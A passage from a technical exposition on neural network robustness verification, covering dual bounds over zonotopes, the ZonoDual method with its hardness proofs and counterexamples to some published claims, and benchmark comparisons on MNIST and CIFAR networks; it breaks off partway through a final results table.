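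The slower methods gave better results in branch and bound. De Palma and colleagues used the same branch and bound algorithm with five bounding methods. They tested 100 robustness properties on each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with 3,172, 6,244 and 6,756 activations. The table gives the average time and the share of properties that the verifier could not settle within an hour. Each unsettled property counts as one hour in the average.

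| Bounding method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of CROWN and Wong–Kolter | 2,418 s, 66% | 3,043 s, 84% | 2,055 s, 53% |
| Linear program, Gurobi | 1,352 s, 25% | 1,237 s, 17% | 783 s, 7% |
| Dual of Dvijotham and colleagues | 813 s, 20% | 639 s, 13% | 257 s, 4% |
| Decomposition, supergradient | 776 s, 19% | 562 s, 12% | 229 s, 3% |
| Decomposition, proximal | 809 s, 20% | 499 s, 10% | 207 s, 3% |

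On the base network, branch and bound examined an average of about 7,000 cases with Gurobi and about 166,000 with the proximal method. Gurobi needed fewer cases because its bounds were tighter, but the proximal method was so much faster per case that it finished sooner. CROWN and the Wong–Kolter method were even faster per case, but their bounds were too loose, which raised the number of cases to more than 700,000. De Palma and colleagues also explain this by noting that, after a split, an iterative method can start from the previous case's multipliers, whereas a single backward pass has to start afresh.

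Choosing between the decomposition and the older dual made much less difference than choosing between an iterative method and Gurobi. On the base network, the proximal method performed about as well as the older dual. The decomposition's advantage was clearer on the two larger networks, where the proximal method reduced the average time by about a fifth.

Hardware explains part of the advantage over Gurobi. The dual methods ran on a GPU and handled 200 or 300 cases at once, while Gurobi used six processor cores. In the 2020 tests, when Gurobi had only one core, the proximal method was nearly eight times as fast on the deep network. In the 2021 tests, when Gurobi had six, it was less than four times as fast, although the two papers tested different sets of properties. These methods are therefore fast largely because their computations suit a GPU, and box bounds keep those computations simple.

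## Using zonotopes inside the dual problem

For every hidden layer, the dual function needs a set that contains all the pre-activations the layer can produce. With a box, the copy zB in the running network can take the value (2, 2), which no input produces, and the best bound is -0.5. Jordan and colleagues replace the box with a zonotope and leave the rest of the decomposition unchanged, including the multipliers and the problem over x.

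Weak duality makes the new bounds valid, as it did the old ones. The set can have any shape as long as it contains every reachable vector of pre-activations, and DeepZ computes such a zonotope for every layer. At any fixed ρ, the zonotope also gives a bound at least as high as the smallest box around it would, because each hidden layer's problem minimises the same function over a subset of the box.

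### The running network

The zonotope for (z1, z2) is the diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (-2, 0) and (0, -2), which contains exactly the points with |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. The dual function is still 2.5 plus a minimum over x and a minimum over zB, but zB now ranges over the diamond.

- At ρ = (0, 0), the problem over x contributes nothing. The two ReLUs add up to at most 2 in the diamond, so the problem over zB contributes -2, and the bound is 0.5.
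- At ρ = (-0.5, -0.5), the problem over x contributes -1. For each neuron, -ReLU(z) + 0.5z equals -0.5|z|, so the problem over zB also contributes -1. The bound is again 0.5.

Either choice proves f is positive. With boxes, the same multipliers gave bounds of -1.5 and -0.5. Since 0.5 is the true minimum, no other multipliers can give a better bound.

The convex relaxation barrier does not apply here, because the zonotope constrains the two neurons jointly. At the input (1, 0), zA = (1, 1). With the box, each neuron could mix the values 2 and -2 so that zB averaged to (1, 1) while each activation averaged to 1.5. In the diamond, (1, 1) lies on the edge from (2, 0) to (0, 2). Points of the diamond can average to a point on an edge only if they all lie on that edge, where the activations always add up to 2.

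The bound is exact here, as it is for any network with one hidden layer and a box of inputs. The pre-activations are an affine function of the input, so the first zonotope contains exactly the reachable points. At ρ = (0, 0), the dual function minimises the output over those points, which is the original problem. In a deeper network, the bound may be below the true minimum, because the zonotopes from the second hidden layer onwards usually contain unreachable points and the multipliers can only make the copies agree on average.

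### ReLU programs

With a zonotope, the problem for one hidden layer is to

minimise w·ReLU(z) - ρ·z over z in Z(c, E),

where w contains the coefficients of the activations, as before. Jordan and colleagues call this a ReLU program. Over a box, it splits into one problem per neuron. Over a zonotope it generally doesn't, because neurons share noise symbols, and choosing the best value for one neuron restricts the others.

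A ReLU program is itself a verification problem for a small network. To see this, use the identity z = ReLU(z) - ReLU(-z), in which one of the two terms is always zero. Substituting it for the plain z gives

w·ReLU(z) - ρ·z = (w - ρ)·ReLU(z) + ρ·ReLU(-z).

Substituting z = c + Ey turns the right-hand side into the output of a network with one hidden layer, whose input y lies in the box [-1, 1]^m, where m is the number of generators. The hidden layer has two neurons for each original one, with pre-activations c + Ey and -c - Ey and output weights w - ρ and ρ. For the running network at ρ = (-0.5, -0.5), all four output weights equal -0.5, and the output is -0.5(|z1| + |z2|), as above.

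Jordan and colleagues prove this direction, which on its own shows only that a ReLU program is no harder than verifying a network with one hidden layer (which they call two-layer because they count the output layer). Conversely, the pre-activations of any such network with a box of inputs fill a zonotope, so minimising the network's output is, up to a constant, the ReLU program with ρ = 0 and w equal to the output weights. The two problems are therefore equivalent, and the dual replaces one deep verification problem with a separate shallow one for each hidden layer.

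### How hard they are

Verification is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output, so ReLU programs are NP-hard too. Jordan and colleagues cite Katz and colleagues for this, but Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) point out in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that, for one hidden layer, the cited proof needs more outputs than inputs. A ReLU program has a single output, so that proof does not quite cover it. Froese, Grillo and Skutella give a proof that covers a single output. It starts from the problem of deciding whether the nodes of a graph with positive and negative edge weights can be divided into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight.

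Give each node i an input xi, and let the network compute the sum of

(weight of edge ij)·(ReLU(xi - xj) + ReLU(xj - xi))

over all edges. Each bracket equals |xi - xj|. If the inputs are 1 in one group and 0 in the other, the output is the total weight between the groups. Any other input gives a combination of such totals with nonnegative coefficients, so the output can be positive only if some division has a positive total. Proving that the output never exceeds zero is therefore as hard as ruling out every division.

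The same paper also expresses this kind of verification as a question about zonotopes alone. For a fixed x, ReLU(v·x) is the largest value of y·x for y on the segment from the origin to v. If a network has no biases and its output weights are all 1 or -1, the segments for the neurons with weight 1 add up to a zonotope Z⁺, and those for the neurons with weight -1 add up to a zonotope Z⁻. The output is never positive if and only if Z⁺ lies inside Z⁻. For example, in the network ReLU(2·x1) - ReLU(x1 + x2) - ReLU(x1 - x2), Z⁺ is the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0), which is a diagonal of the parallelogram Z⁻, so the output is never positive.

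When the zonotope has few generators, we can solve a ReLU program by splitting it into linear programs. With n neurons and m generators, the equations z_i = 0 define n hyperplanes that cut the m-dimensional space of noise symbols into at most about n^m regions. The objective is linear on each region, so one linear program per region is enough. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) describes this method for networks of any depth and proves that it is essentially the best possible. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that 3SAT takes exponential time, every algorithm needs an exponent that grows at least in proportion to m. In the theorem, m is the number of network inputs, which for a ReLU program is the number of generators.

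Their proof starts from a graph whose nodes have k colours. It asks for k nodes, one of each colour, that are all joined to one another. The network has one input per colour, and the value of the input selects a node. It relies on two tools:

- Three ReLUs form a spike, ReLU(t + 1) - 2·ReLU(t) + ReLU(t - 1), which is 1 at t = 0 and 0 once |t| reaches 1. The network scales t to make its spikes narrow.
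- Each node has a number from a Sidon set, a set of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The sum of two inputs therefore identifies a pair of nodes.

For each colour, the network adds spikes where that colour's input equals the number of one of its nodes. For each pair of colours, it adds spikes where the sum of the two inputs matches an edge. The output reaches k + k(k - 1)/2 only if the k nodes exist, and otherwise it stays at least 1 lower. The network needs only k inputs however large the graph is, so a much faster algorithm for networks with few inputs would also solve the graph problem faster than the hypothesis allows.

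### Zonotopes with an invertible generator matrix

If E is square and invertible, the zonotope is a parallelepiped, the image of a cube under an invertible affine map. Jordan and colleagues leave open whether ReLU programs are still hard over these simpler sets. The following argument, which is not from their paper, shows that the programs are still hard.

Start from any problem of minimising v·ReLU(Ax + b) over x in [-1, 1]^m, with n hidden neurons. We know that this is NP-hard. Give each hidden neuron i a private noise symbol η_i, and consider the vectors (x, t) with

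t = Ax + b′ + η.

These vectors form a zonotope in m + n dimensions. Its generator matrix has the identity in both diagonal blocks, A in the lower left and zeros in the upper right, so the matrix is invertible. The objective to minimise over this zonotope is v·ReLU(t), with zero weight on the coordinates x.

For any fixed x, each η_i affects only its own neuron. If v_i is positive, the best choice is η_i = -1, since ReLU never decreases, and we cancel this shift by setting b′_i = b_i + 1. If v_i is negative, the best choice is η_i = 1, and we set b′_i = b_i - 1. If v_i is zero, the neuron doesn't affect the objective. The minimum over the parallelepiped then equals the minimum of the original problem, so an efficient algorithm for parallelepipeds would solve every ReLU program efficiently.

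For the running network, both output weights are -1, so t1 = x1 + x2 - 1 + η1 and t2 = x1 - x2 - 1 + η2. Setting η1 = η2 = 1 recovers z1 and z2, and the minimum is -2, as before.

### Splitting the zonotope into blocks

Having many generators is not a problem when there are few neurons, because there are few combinations of signs to check. ZonoDual therefore divides a layer's neurons into small blocks and solves a separate ReLU program for each block.

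Let h_i(z_i) = w_i·ReLU(z_i) - ρ_i·z_i be neuron i's share of the objective, and divide the neurons into blocks S1, ..., Sr. Then

min over Z of Σᵢ h_i(z_i) ≥ Σⱼ (min over Z of Σ_{i in Sj} h_i(z_i)).

To prove this, let z* be a point that attains the minimum on the left. The objective at z* is the sum of the blocks' values at z*, and each block's value there is at least that block's minimum. The right-hand side is therefore a valid lower bound, even if different blocks attain their minima at different points of the zonotope.

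The minimum for a block depends only on the block's own rows of c and E, which define the projection of the zonotope onto those neurons. Splitting the layer amounts to giving each block its own copy of the noise symbols. Blocks of one neuron give the smallest box around the zonotope, while a single block containing the whole layer keeps the zonotope exactly. Merging two blocks at the same ρ never lowers the bound, so a verifier can choose how much computation to use to tighten it.

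Jordan and colleagues also tried keeping the zonotope whole and solving the ReLU program approximately during dual ascent. They used several algorithms, including Frank-Wolfe and a modified simplex method, but the resulting steps did not lead to good multipliers. They suspect that dual ascent needs exact minimisers, which are practical to compute for small blocks.

### Solving a pair of neurons exactly

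Blocks of two neurons are particularly convenient. The axes divide the plane into four quadrants, and on each quadrant both ReLUs are linear. The part of the zonotope in a quadrant is a convex polygon, so the minimum there occurs at one of its corners. Across all four quadrants, these corners can only be

- corners of the zonotope itself,
- points where its boundary crosses an axis, or
- the origin, if the zonotope contains it.

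A zonotope with m generators in the plane has 2m corners, provided that no two generators are parallel. (We can add parallel generators together after making them point the same way.) To list the corners:

1. Change the sign of any generator whose first entry is negative. This leaves the zonotope unchanged, because noise symbols range over [-1, 1]. If a generator is vertical, make it point upwards.
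2. Start at the leftmost corner, which is the centre minus all the generators.
3. Sort the generators by slope, steepest upward slope first. Add twice each generator in turn, and record the point reached each time. This traces the upper boundary from left to right.
4. Reflect these points through the centre, replacing v with 2c - v, to get the lower boundary.

This works because every edge of the zonotope is parallel to one generator and twice its length, and the slope of the upper boundary falls from left to right. Sorting takes time proportional to m log m. Everything else takes time proportional to m, including one pass along the boundary to find where it crosses the axes.

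For the diamond, the centre is (0, 0) and the generators are (1, 1) and (1, -1). We start at (-2, 0), add (2, 2) to reach (0, 2), and add (2, -2) to reach (2, 0). Reflecting the middle point gives (0, -2). All four corners already lie on the axes, so the only other candidate is the origin. We can now evaluate -ReLU(z1) - ReLU(z2) - ρ·z at each candidate:

| Candidate | ρ = (0, 0) | ρ = (-0.5, -0.5) | ρ = (-1, -1) |
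|---|---|---|---|
| (-2, 0) | 0 | -1 | -2 |
| (0, 2) | -2 | -1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | -2 | -1 | 0 |
| (0, -2) | 0 | -1 | -2 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest value | -2 | -1 | -2 |
| Problem over x | 0 | -1 | -2 |
| Bound on f | 0.5 | 0.5 | -1.5 |

The last column shows that poor multipliers can still ruin the bound, although a box does even worse there, at -3.5.

Jordan and colleagues write that a zonotope contains the origin only if it crosses both axes twice. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. A thin zonotope around the segment from (-1, -2) to (2, 1) crosses each axis twice, near (1, 0) and (0, -1), but misses the origin. A correct test checks whether the two crossings of one axis lie on opposite sides of zero, or whether either is at zero. Including the origin by mistake can only lower the computed minimum, so the bound remains valid, but leaving it out by mistake can make the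 bound too high to be valid. For example, 0.5|z1| + 0.5|z2| equals 1 at every corner of the diamond but 0 at the origin.

The candidates do not depend on ρ, so the verifier lists them once and then only evaluates the objective at each step of dual ascent. The best candidate for each pair supplies two entries of zB* for the supergradient. Each step still takes much more work than with boxes. In the earlier example with 500 neurons and 3,284 generators, the 250 pairs have about 1.6 million corners, whereas a box needs only three candidates per neuron, or 1,500 in total.

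This solver depends on the ReLU being piecewise linear. With a sigmoid, the minimum can lie inside the polygon or partway along an edge, so checking a finite list of corners is no longer enough. Jordan and colleagues think two-dimensional problems with sigmoids might be solvable, but with a much more complicated method.

### Choosing the pairs

Whether the zonotope helps at all can depend on which neurons are paired. The following example is not from Jordan and colleagues' paper. Suppose we duplicate both hidden neurons of the running network, so that z3 = z1 and z4 = z2, and minimise -a1 - a2 - a3 - a4. The true minimum is -4.

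If we pair z1 with z2 and z3 with z4, each pair fills the diamond and contributes -2 at ρ = 0, for a total of -4, which is exact. If we instead pair each neuron with its duplicate, each pair fills the segment from (-2, -2) to (2, 2), and the two segments no longer constrain each other. At ρ = 0, each contributes -4, for a total of -8. Even with the best multipliers, the bound is only -6, the same as with boxes.

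The segment is as unlike a box as a set can be, since it has no area. But the objective rewards large values of both neurons, and the best corner of the box, (2, 2), belongs to the segment. Suppose we change the objective to -a1 - a2 + a3 + a4, whose true minimum is 0 because the duplicates cancel. Now pairing the duplicates gives the exact answer and the diamonds do not. With the best multipliers in every case, the bounds are:

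| Objective | Boxes | Pairs (z1, z2), (z3, z4) | Pairs (z1, z3), (z2, z4) | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -a1 - a2 - a3 - a4 | -6 | -4 | -6 | -4 |
| -a1 - a2 + a3 + a4 | -2 | -1 | 0 | 0 |

No pairing is best for every property, then. Jordan and colleagues use heuristics that ignore the objective and look for pairs that would lose a lot if a rectangle replaced them. For fully connected layers, their similarity score for neurons i and j is entry (i, j) of

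|E||E|ᵀ,

where |E| contains the absolute values of the entries of E. A score of zero means that the two neurons share no noise symbol, so their projection is a rectangle and pairing them gains nothing. The algorithm goes through the neurons in order and matches each free neuron with the free partner that has the highest score.

In the duplicated network, every entry of |E| is 1, so every pair scores 2. The diamond and the segment therefore get the same score, and the pairing the algorithm picks depends on the order of the neurons. Without the absolute values, the score would be 0 for z1 and z2 but 2 for z1 and z3, so the algorithm would choose the wrong pairs for the first objective.

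The score matrix has one entry for every pair of neurons, so it gets very large for a large convolutional layer. Such a layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image, and each filter produces a grid of neurons called a channel. Jordan and colleagues use two quicker rules for these layers. The spatial rule pairs neighbouring neurons in the same channel, and the depthwise rule pairs neurons at the same position in different channels. Both rules pair neurons that usually depend on many of the same pixels. Random pairs often depend on separate parts of the image, so their zonotopes are rectangles. Still, Jordan and colleagues describe the gains over random pairing as minor.

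The example also shows a gap in one of their guarantees. They argue that their method must beat the bound it starts from because ρ = 0 is always available. This is true if a single block contains the whole layer, but with pairs of duplicates, ρ = 0 gives -8 for the first objective, while DeepZ gives -6. The Wong–Kolter multipliers are a safer reference point because with boxes they already reproduce the DeepZ bound, and pairs can only match or improve on boxes at the same multipliers.

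### Larger blocks

For blocks of more than two neurons, ZonoDual uses a mixed-integer program (MIP), an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The noise symbols y are continuous variables, and z = c + Ey. Each unstable neuron gets one extra variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, along with the constraints

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z - l(1 - δ).

The constraints force a = z and z ≥ 0 when δ = 1, and a = 0 and z ≤ 0 when δ = 0, so the encoding is exact. If δ could take any value between 0 and 1, we would get the triangle relaxation again, since the largest a would occur at δ = (z - l)/(u - l).

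A block of k unstable neurons has up to 2^k combinations of δ, but solvers usually rule out most of them without examining each one. The solver maintains a proven lower bound on the block's minimum while it runs. A verifier can stop the solver early and use that bound, because any lower bound on a block's minimum gives a valid lower bound on f.

### Combining a zonotope with a box

A verifier often has both a box H and a zonotope Z for a layer. The box might come from interval arithmetic or from stagewise bounding, which runs the bounding algorithm on every hidden neuron in turn. If both sets are valid, every reachable pre-activation vector lies in both.

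Jordan and colleagues use this to modify the DeepZ transformer. For each neuron, they intersect its range in Z with its range in H and compute the slope λ and the offset μ from the resulting interval [l, u]. They apply λ and μ to the neuron's row in Z as usual. This is sound for all points in both sets, since ReLU(z) - λz stays between 0 and 2μ there.

Suppose the running network had a second hidden layer with a neuron whose pre-activation is t = a1 + a2. The zonotope gives the range [-1, 3] and interval arithmetic gives [0, 4]. DeepZ alone would treat the neuron as unstable and add a noise symbol. The intersection of the two ranges is [0, 3], so the neuron is stable and its row passes through unchanged. If a later layer computes ReLU(t) - t, the combined method gives exactly 0, while DeepZ alone gives [-0.75, 1].

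Jordan and colleagues claim that whenever Z is not already inside H, the modified transformer produces a zonotope strictly inside DeepZ's. A single neuron gives a counterexample. Let Z = [-2, 2], with z = 2ε1, and let H = [0, 2]. The intersection is [0, 2], so the modified transformer treats the neuron as stable and outputs a = 2ε1, with range [-2, 2]. This range contains all the true activations, which lie in [0, 2], but it is not inside DeepZ's. DeepZ gives 0.5 + ε1 + 0.5ε2, with range [-1, 2].

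The proof of the claim wrongly assumes that a narrower interval reduces both the slope and the error. The error shrinks, but the slope λ = u/(u - l) grows as l increases towards zero. Here λ rises from 0.5 to 1, which stretches the part of Z outside H.

Lowering u reduces the slope, but the claim can still fail if neurons depend on each other. Let z1 = z2 = 2ε1, and suppose the box adds only the bound z1 ≤ 1. In DeepZ's output, the two activations differ by at most 1. The modified transformer uses slope 1/3 for the first neuron and 1/2 for the second, so its output contains the point (2/3, 2), where the activations differ by 4/3.

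Keeping the box as well as the zonotope fixes this. In the one-neuron example, applying the ReLU to H gives [0, 2], and intersecting this with the zonotope's range of [-2, 2] leaves exactly the true activations. The intersection of a zonotope and a box is generally not a zonotope, so the verifier stores the two sets separately and propagates both.

The verifier can then solve each ReLU program over the intersection of the zonotope and the box H. For a pair of neurons, intersecting a polygon of 2m sides with a rectangle leaves at most 2m + 4 corners. Adding up to four axis crossings and the origin gives at most 2m + 9 candidate points, and finding them still takes time proportional to m log m. For larger blocks, the box adds only a lower and an upper limit on each pre-activation to the MIP, and Jordan and colleagues find that these limits often make the MIP faster to solve. At the same multipliers,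 the intersection also gives a bound at least as high as H alone does. The zonotope alone doesn't guarantee this if H is narrower for some neurons.

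## Running ZonoDual: settings, time and measured bounds

ZonoDual has three phases. It propagates zonotopes to get a valid set for every hidden layer, then adjusts the multipliers while treating the neurons in pairs, and finally solves larger blocks exactly, using the multipliers from the second phase. The second phase evaluates the dual function about a thousand times, so each evaluation has to be quick. The last phase evaluates it only once, so it can use mixed-integer programs, which are slower.

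### The procedure

To bound a single output, Jordan and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Propagate the input box with both DeepZ and interval arithmetic. Use the narrower of the resulting ranges to choose each ReLU's slope, and store the zonotope of every hidden layer.
2. Set the multipliers to the Wong–Kolter values, which take one backward pass with the slopes from step 1.
3. Divide each layer's neurons into pairs and list the candidate points of each pair's zonotope.
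4. Run 1,000 steps of Adam. Each step picks the best candidate for every pair, adds up the minima to get a bound, and moves the multipliers along the supergradient. For MNIST, the step size starts at 0.01 and shrinks by a quarter every 100 steps. For CIFAR-10, it starts at 0.0025 and halves every 200 steps.
5. Merge the pairs in the last hidden layer into blocks of 20 neurons. Keep the multipliers fixed, solve one MIP per block with Gurobi, and add the results to the minima from the rest of the network.

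ZD-2D is the bound after step 4, and ZD-MIP is the bound after step 5. A verifier can stop as soon as a dual value is positive. On the running network this happens at the first evaluation, where the Wong–Kolter multipliers are (-0.5, -0.5), the only pair of neurons fills the diamond, and the bound is 0.5.

### Choosing the settings

With plain DeepZ zonotopes and the Wong–Kolter multipliers, the first dual value cannot be lower than DeepZ's bound on the output. If it is lower, the code has a bug.

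A large number of generators is a warning sign at this stage. MNIST FFNet, the smallest of the four networks on which Jordan and colleagues compared bounds, has 784 inputs and hidden layers of 512, 256, 128 and 64 neurons. If all the hidden neurons were unstable, each dual ascent step would have to check about 1.04 million corners. In practice, 1,000 steps on this network took 5.6 seconds.

The step size matters most for the ascent. If the bound drops in the first few steps and doesn't recover, the steps are too long. If it is still climbing at step 1,000, either the step size shrank too fast or the run was too short. The difference between the two copies of a layer is a poor measure of convergence, because it can stay large even at the best multipliers. In the running network at ρ = (-0.5, -0.5), the program may return zA = (2, 0) and zB = (-2, 0), which differ by (4, 0), although the bound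 of 0.5 is already exact. Adam's first step would then move ρ1 to -0.49 and lower the bound to 0.48. Jordan and colleagues report the value at the last step instead of the highest one, so their ZD-2D figures may be slightly lower than the method's best.

The paper also gives two accounts of how it pairs neurons. In the main text, fully connected networks use the similarity score and convolutional ones use the spatial rule. In the appendix, all the MNIST networks use the similarity score, including two convolutional ones. Anyone repeating the experiments would have to try both methods, though the paper reports that the choice of pairs made only a minor difference.

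In the evaluation phase, merging only the late layers is often enough, because their problems tend to have the most negative minima. Larger blocks give tighter bounds but take longer. On MNIST FFNet, blocks of 16 neurons in the last hidden layer raised the average bound by 3.7 in 0.3 seconds. In a separate test, blocks of 32 raised it by 4.8 in 1.4 seconds. The improvement from this phase comes entirely from the dependencies that the zonotopes store. Merging would gain nothing with boxes, because the problem over a box already splits exactly into single neurons.

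If Gurobi solves a merged block to optimality, the block's minimum is at least the sum of the minima for the pairs inside it. A lower result means that the solver stopped early or that something is wrong. After an early stop, the verifier can use the sum of the pairs' minima for that block, because it is also a valid lower bound. Early stops and widely varying running times are signs that the blocks are too large.

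### What each phase adds

Jordan and colleagues measured the phases separately on MNIST FFNet, averaging over the first 1,000 MNIST images. They tried three ways of computing the initial sets. One uses boxes from BDD+, their name for Bunel and colleagues' proximal method, which here bounds every hidden neuron in turn. The table shows the average bound minus that of the linear program with triangles, and the cumulative time.

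| Initial sets | Before ascent | After ascent on pairs | After MIPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepZ | -3.9, 0.005 s | +2.9, 5.6 s | +7.7, 7.0 s |
| DeepZ and interval arithmetic | -3.9, 0.024 s | +2.9, 5.6 s | +7.7, 6.9 s |
| DeepZ and BDD+ boxes | +5.3, 4.9 s | +6.4, 10.5 s | +10.1, 11.5 s |

DeepZ's bound starts well below the linear program's, and the ascent raises it above. The MIPs then add 4.8 in 1.4 seconds, a much faster gain than the ascent's 6.8 in 5.6 seconds, but they depend on the multipliers that the ascent found. Interval arithmetic makes no visible difference on this network. The advantage of the BDD+ boxes shrinks from 9.2 before the ascent to 2.4 at the end.

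The main text describes this experiment but prints a table from a longer run, and its figures look incompatible with the appendix's. The text describes the bounds as relative to the linear program's, yet the averages with plain zonotopes are -16.52 after 1,000 steps on pairs and -11.73 after the first MIPs. The two tables agree if the main text's figures are the bounds themselves. Subtracting the appendix's differences gives -16.52 - 2.9 = -19.42 and -11.73 - 7.7 = -19.43, and the rows with BDD+ boxes give the same two numbers. The linear program's average bound was therefore almost certainly about -19.4.

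On this reading, the longer run is useful for choosing settings. After the first MIPs, it continues with 50 steps of dual ascent that solve MIPs at every step, and then evaluates the dual once more with larger blocks:

| Initial sets | Ascent on pairs | First MIPs | 50 steps with MIPs | Larger blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | -16.52, 6.0 s | -11.73, 7.4 s | -10.95, 161 s | -5.63, 169 s |
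| Zonotopes and BDD+ boxes | -13.02, 11.3 s | -9.33, 12.5 s | -8.96, 101 s | -4.47, 107 s |

The 50 steps with MIPs took most of the time and raised the average bound by less than 1. The final evaluation took 6 to 8 seconds and raised it by 4.5 to 5.3. Some of that gain may depend on the improved multipliers, since nobody tested the larger blocks without them. Still, these results support saving the MIPs for the end. The average bound is still negative after nearly three minutes per image, so it remains well short of a proof.

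### Bounding only the output

The wider tests used four networks:

- MNIST FFNet, fully connected, with 960 hidden neurons;
- MNIST Deep, with four convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer, 5,196 neurons in all;
- MNIST Wide, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer, 4,804 neurons in all;
- CIFAR SGD, with the same arrangement as MNIST Wide and 6,244 neurons.

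Jordan and colleagues trained the MNIST networks against attacks with ε = 0.1 and tested them at the same ε. The CIFAR network had ordinary training, and they tested it at ε = 5/255. For each image they bounded only the score of the correct class minus the score of the next class in numerical order, so a positive bound would rule out misclassification as that next class but not as any other.

ZonoDual's baselines included BDD+, the linear program (LP), and two methods based on a tighter relaxation by Anderson and colleagues, which considers all the inputs of a neuron together. The method labelled "Anderson" adds one constraint from this relaxation per neuron to the linear program. The active set method (AS) works in the dual and picks constraints as it runs. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* describes dual solvers of this kind, which run on a GPU and, like dual ascent,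 can stop at any time with a valid bound.

The next table gives average bounds over 1,000 images and average times per image. The published averages are relative to ZD-2D, but here they are relative to the linear program, as in the first table above.

| Method | MNIST FFNet | MNIST Deep | MNIST Wide | CIFAR SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD+ | -0.6, 1.7 s | -2.0, 2.5 s | -0.5, 1.5 s | -0.3, 1.5 s |
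| LP | 0, 6.2 s | 0, 4.8 s | 0, 5.5 s | 0, 6.2 s |
| Anderson | +1.5, 13.1 s | +0.7, 52.4 s | +1.1, 52.4 s | +0.5, 21.3 s |
| AS | +1.6, 10.7 s | +0.3, 16.9 s | +1.1, 10.4 s | +0.7, 10.2 s |
| ZD-2D | +2.8, 5.7 s | +6.6, 10.9 s | +3.7, 10.2 s | +1.2, 7.6 s |
| ZD-MIP | +6.5, 6.0 s | +24.7, 23.1 s | +12.7, 14.7 s | +6.1, 11.0 s |

ZonoDual has the tightest average bounds on every network, even without MIPs. More than half of ZD-MIP's lead over the linear program comes from the MIPs in the last hidden layer, and about four fifths on CIFAR SGD. But the MIPs make the running time harder to predict. On MNIST Deep, its standard deviation is 0.5 seconds for ZD-2D and 12.4 seconds for ZD-MIP.

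In their abstract, Jordan and colleagues claim to improve on linear programming and Lagrangian methods "in both time and bound tightness". The table supports the claim about tightness but mostly not the one about time, at least when the verifier bounds only the output. ZD-2D is slightly faster than the linear program on MNIST FFNet, slower on CIFAR SGD, and takes about twice as long on the other two networks. BDD+ is faster than ZonoDual on every network, but running it longer cannot make its bounds tighter than ZonoDual's, because it can at best reach the linear program's bound. ZD-2D is both faster and tighter than AS on all four networks.

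These times come from idle machines in a computing cluster with several kinds of GPU. For each image, every method ran on the same machine, which keeps the comparison fair, but the absolute times don't reflect the speed of any one computer.

### Tightening every hidden layer first

The comparison with linear programming changes if the verifier first tightens the bounds on every hidden neuron. Because each neuron needs a lower and an upper bound, this stagewise bounding can require more than 10,000 linear programs per image for MNIST Deep, whereas a GPU can run BDD+ or AS on many neurons at once.

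In these tests, BDD+ or AS computes boxes for all the hidden neurons, and ZonoDual uses them when it bounds the output. ZonoDual does not run stagewise because the code that combines zonotopes with boxes cannot yet process many neurons together. In the table, an arrow marks ZonoDual combined with BDD+ or AS, and AS256 and AS512 are AS run for 256 and 512 iterations. The averages are relative to the linear program run stagewise, so they cannot be compared with those above.

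| Method | MNIST FFNet | MNIST Deep | MNIST Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 0, 90 s | 0, 2,132 s | 0, 387 s |
| BDD+ | -0.6, 5 s | -3.3, 15 s | -0.7, 8 s |
| AS256 | +3.9, 30 s | +3.2, 139 s | +3.3, 45 s |
| AS512 | +5.2, 62 s | +5.1, 289 s | +4.6, 91 s |
| BDD+ → ZonoDual | +5.9, 52 s | +8.2, 52 s | +4.7, 36 s |
| AS256 → ZonoDual | +7.0, 70 s | +10.5, 174 s | +5.6, 73 s |
| AS512 → ZonoDual | +7.4, 100 s | +11.5, 324 s | +5.9, 119 s |

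Here BDD+ combined with ZonoDual gives tighter bounds than linear programming, in less time, on all three networks. On MNIST Deep it is about 41 times as fast. Much of the speed comes from BDD+, which computes the hidden layers' boxes in 15 seconds. ZonoDual then takes about 36 seconds to bound the output and raises the average bound by 11.5.

The extra time is clearly justified on MNIST Deep, where AS512 takes more than five times as long as the combination and gives a looser average bound. On MNIST Wide, the two average bounds are nearly equal, and the combination is faster. The case is weaker on MNIST FFNet, where AS256 takes 30 seconds and the combination takes 52. The main text's statement that ZonoDual with BDD+ boxes is faster than AS256 therefore does not hold for all three networks.

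ZonoDual also had more generous settings here than in the output-only tests. Jordan and colleagues ran 2,000 steps on pairs and, for MNIST Deep and Wide, used blocks of 16 neurons in the second-last hidden layer and 20 in the last. For MNIST FFNet, the appendix lists blocks of 32 in the last layer, with 20 steps of ascent on those blocks, and blocks of 16 everywhere else. They say they adjusted the settings slightly so that AS256 → ZonoDual would be both faster and tighter than AS512. It is both on the two convolutional networks, but on MNIST FFNet it takes 70 seconds to AS512's 62. The baselines mostly used default settings, so some of ZonoDual's advantage may come from tuning.

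### How many images it proves robust

Jordan and colleagues prefer to compare bounds because many robustness benchmarks use much smaller perturbations than typical attacks do. Small perturbations leave branch and bound with fewer cases to split, which can hide differences between bounding methods. But raising a bound from -19 to -12 doesn't prove an image robust, because the bound is still negative. The share of images that a verifier can prove robust is closer to what a user needs. Jordan and colleagues also measured this share, on five other MNIST networks and against all nine rival classes.

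They ran ZonoDual and BDD+ without branch and bound and took the figures for three other methods from an earlier paper. Those methods are CROWN; PRIMA (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021), which relaxes several neurons jointly; and β-CROWN, which combines fast dual bounds with branch and bound.

| Network | ε | CROWN | BDD+ | ZonoDual | PRIMA | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 100 | 0.026 | 16.0%, 1 s | 19.8%, 7 s | 28.5%, 24 s | 51.0%, 159 s | 69.9%, 102 s |
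| 8 × 100 | 0.026 | 18.2%, 1 s | 19.1%, 15 s | 21.8%, 19 s | 42.8%, 301 s | 62.0%, 103 s |
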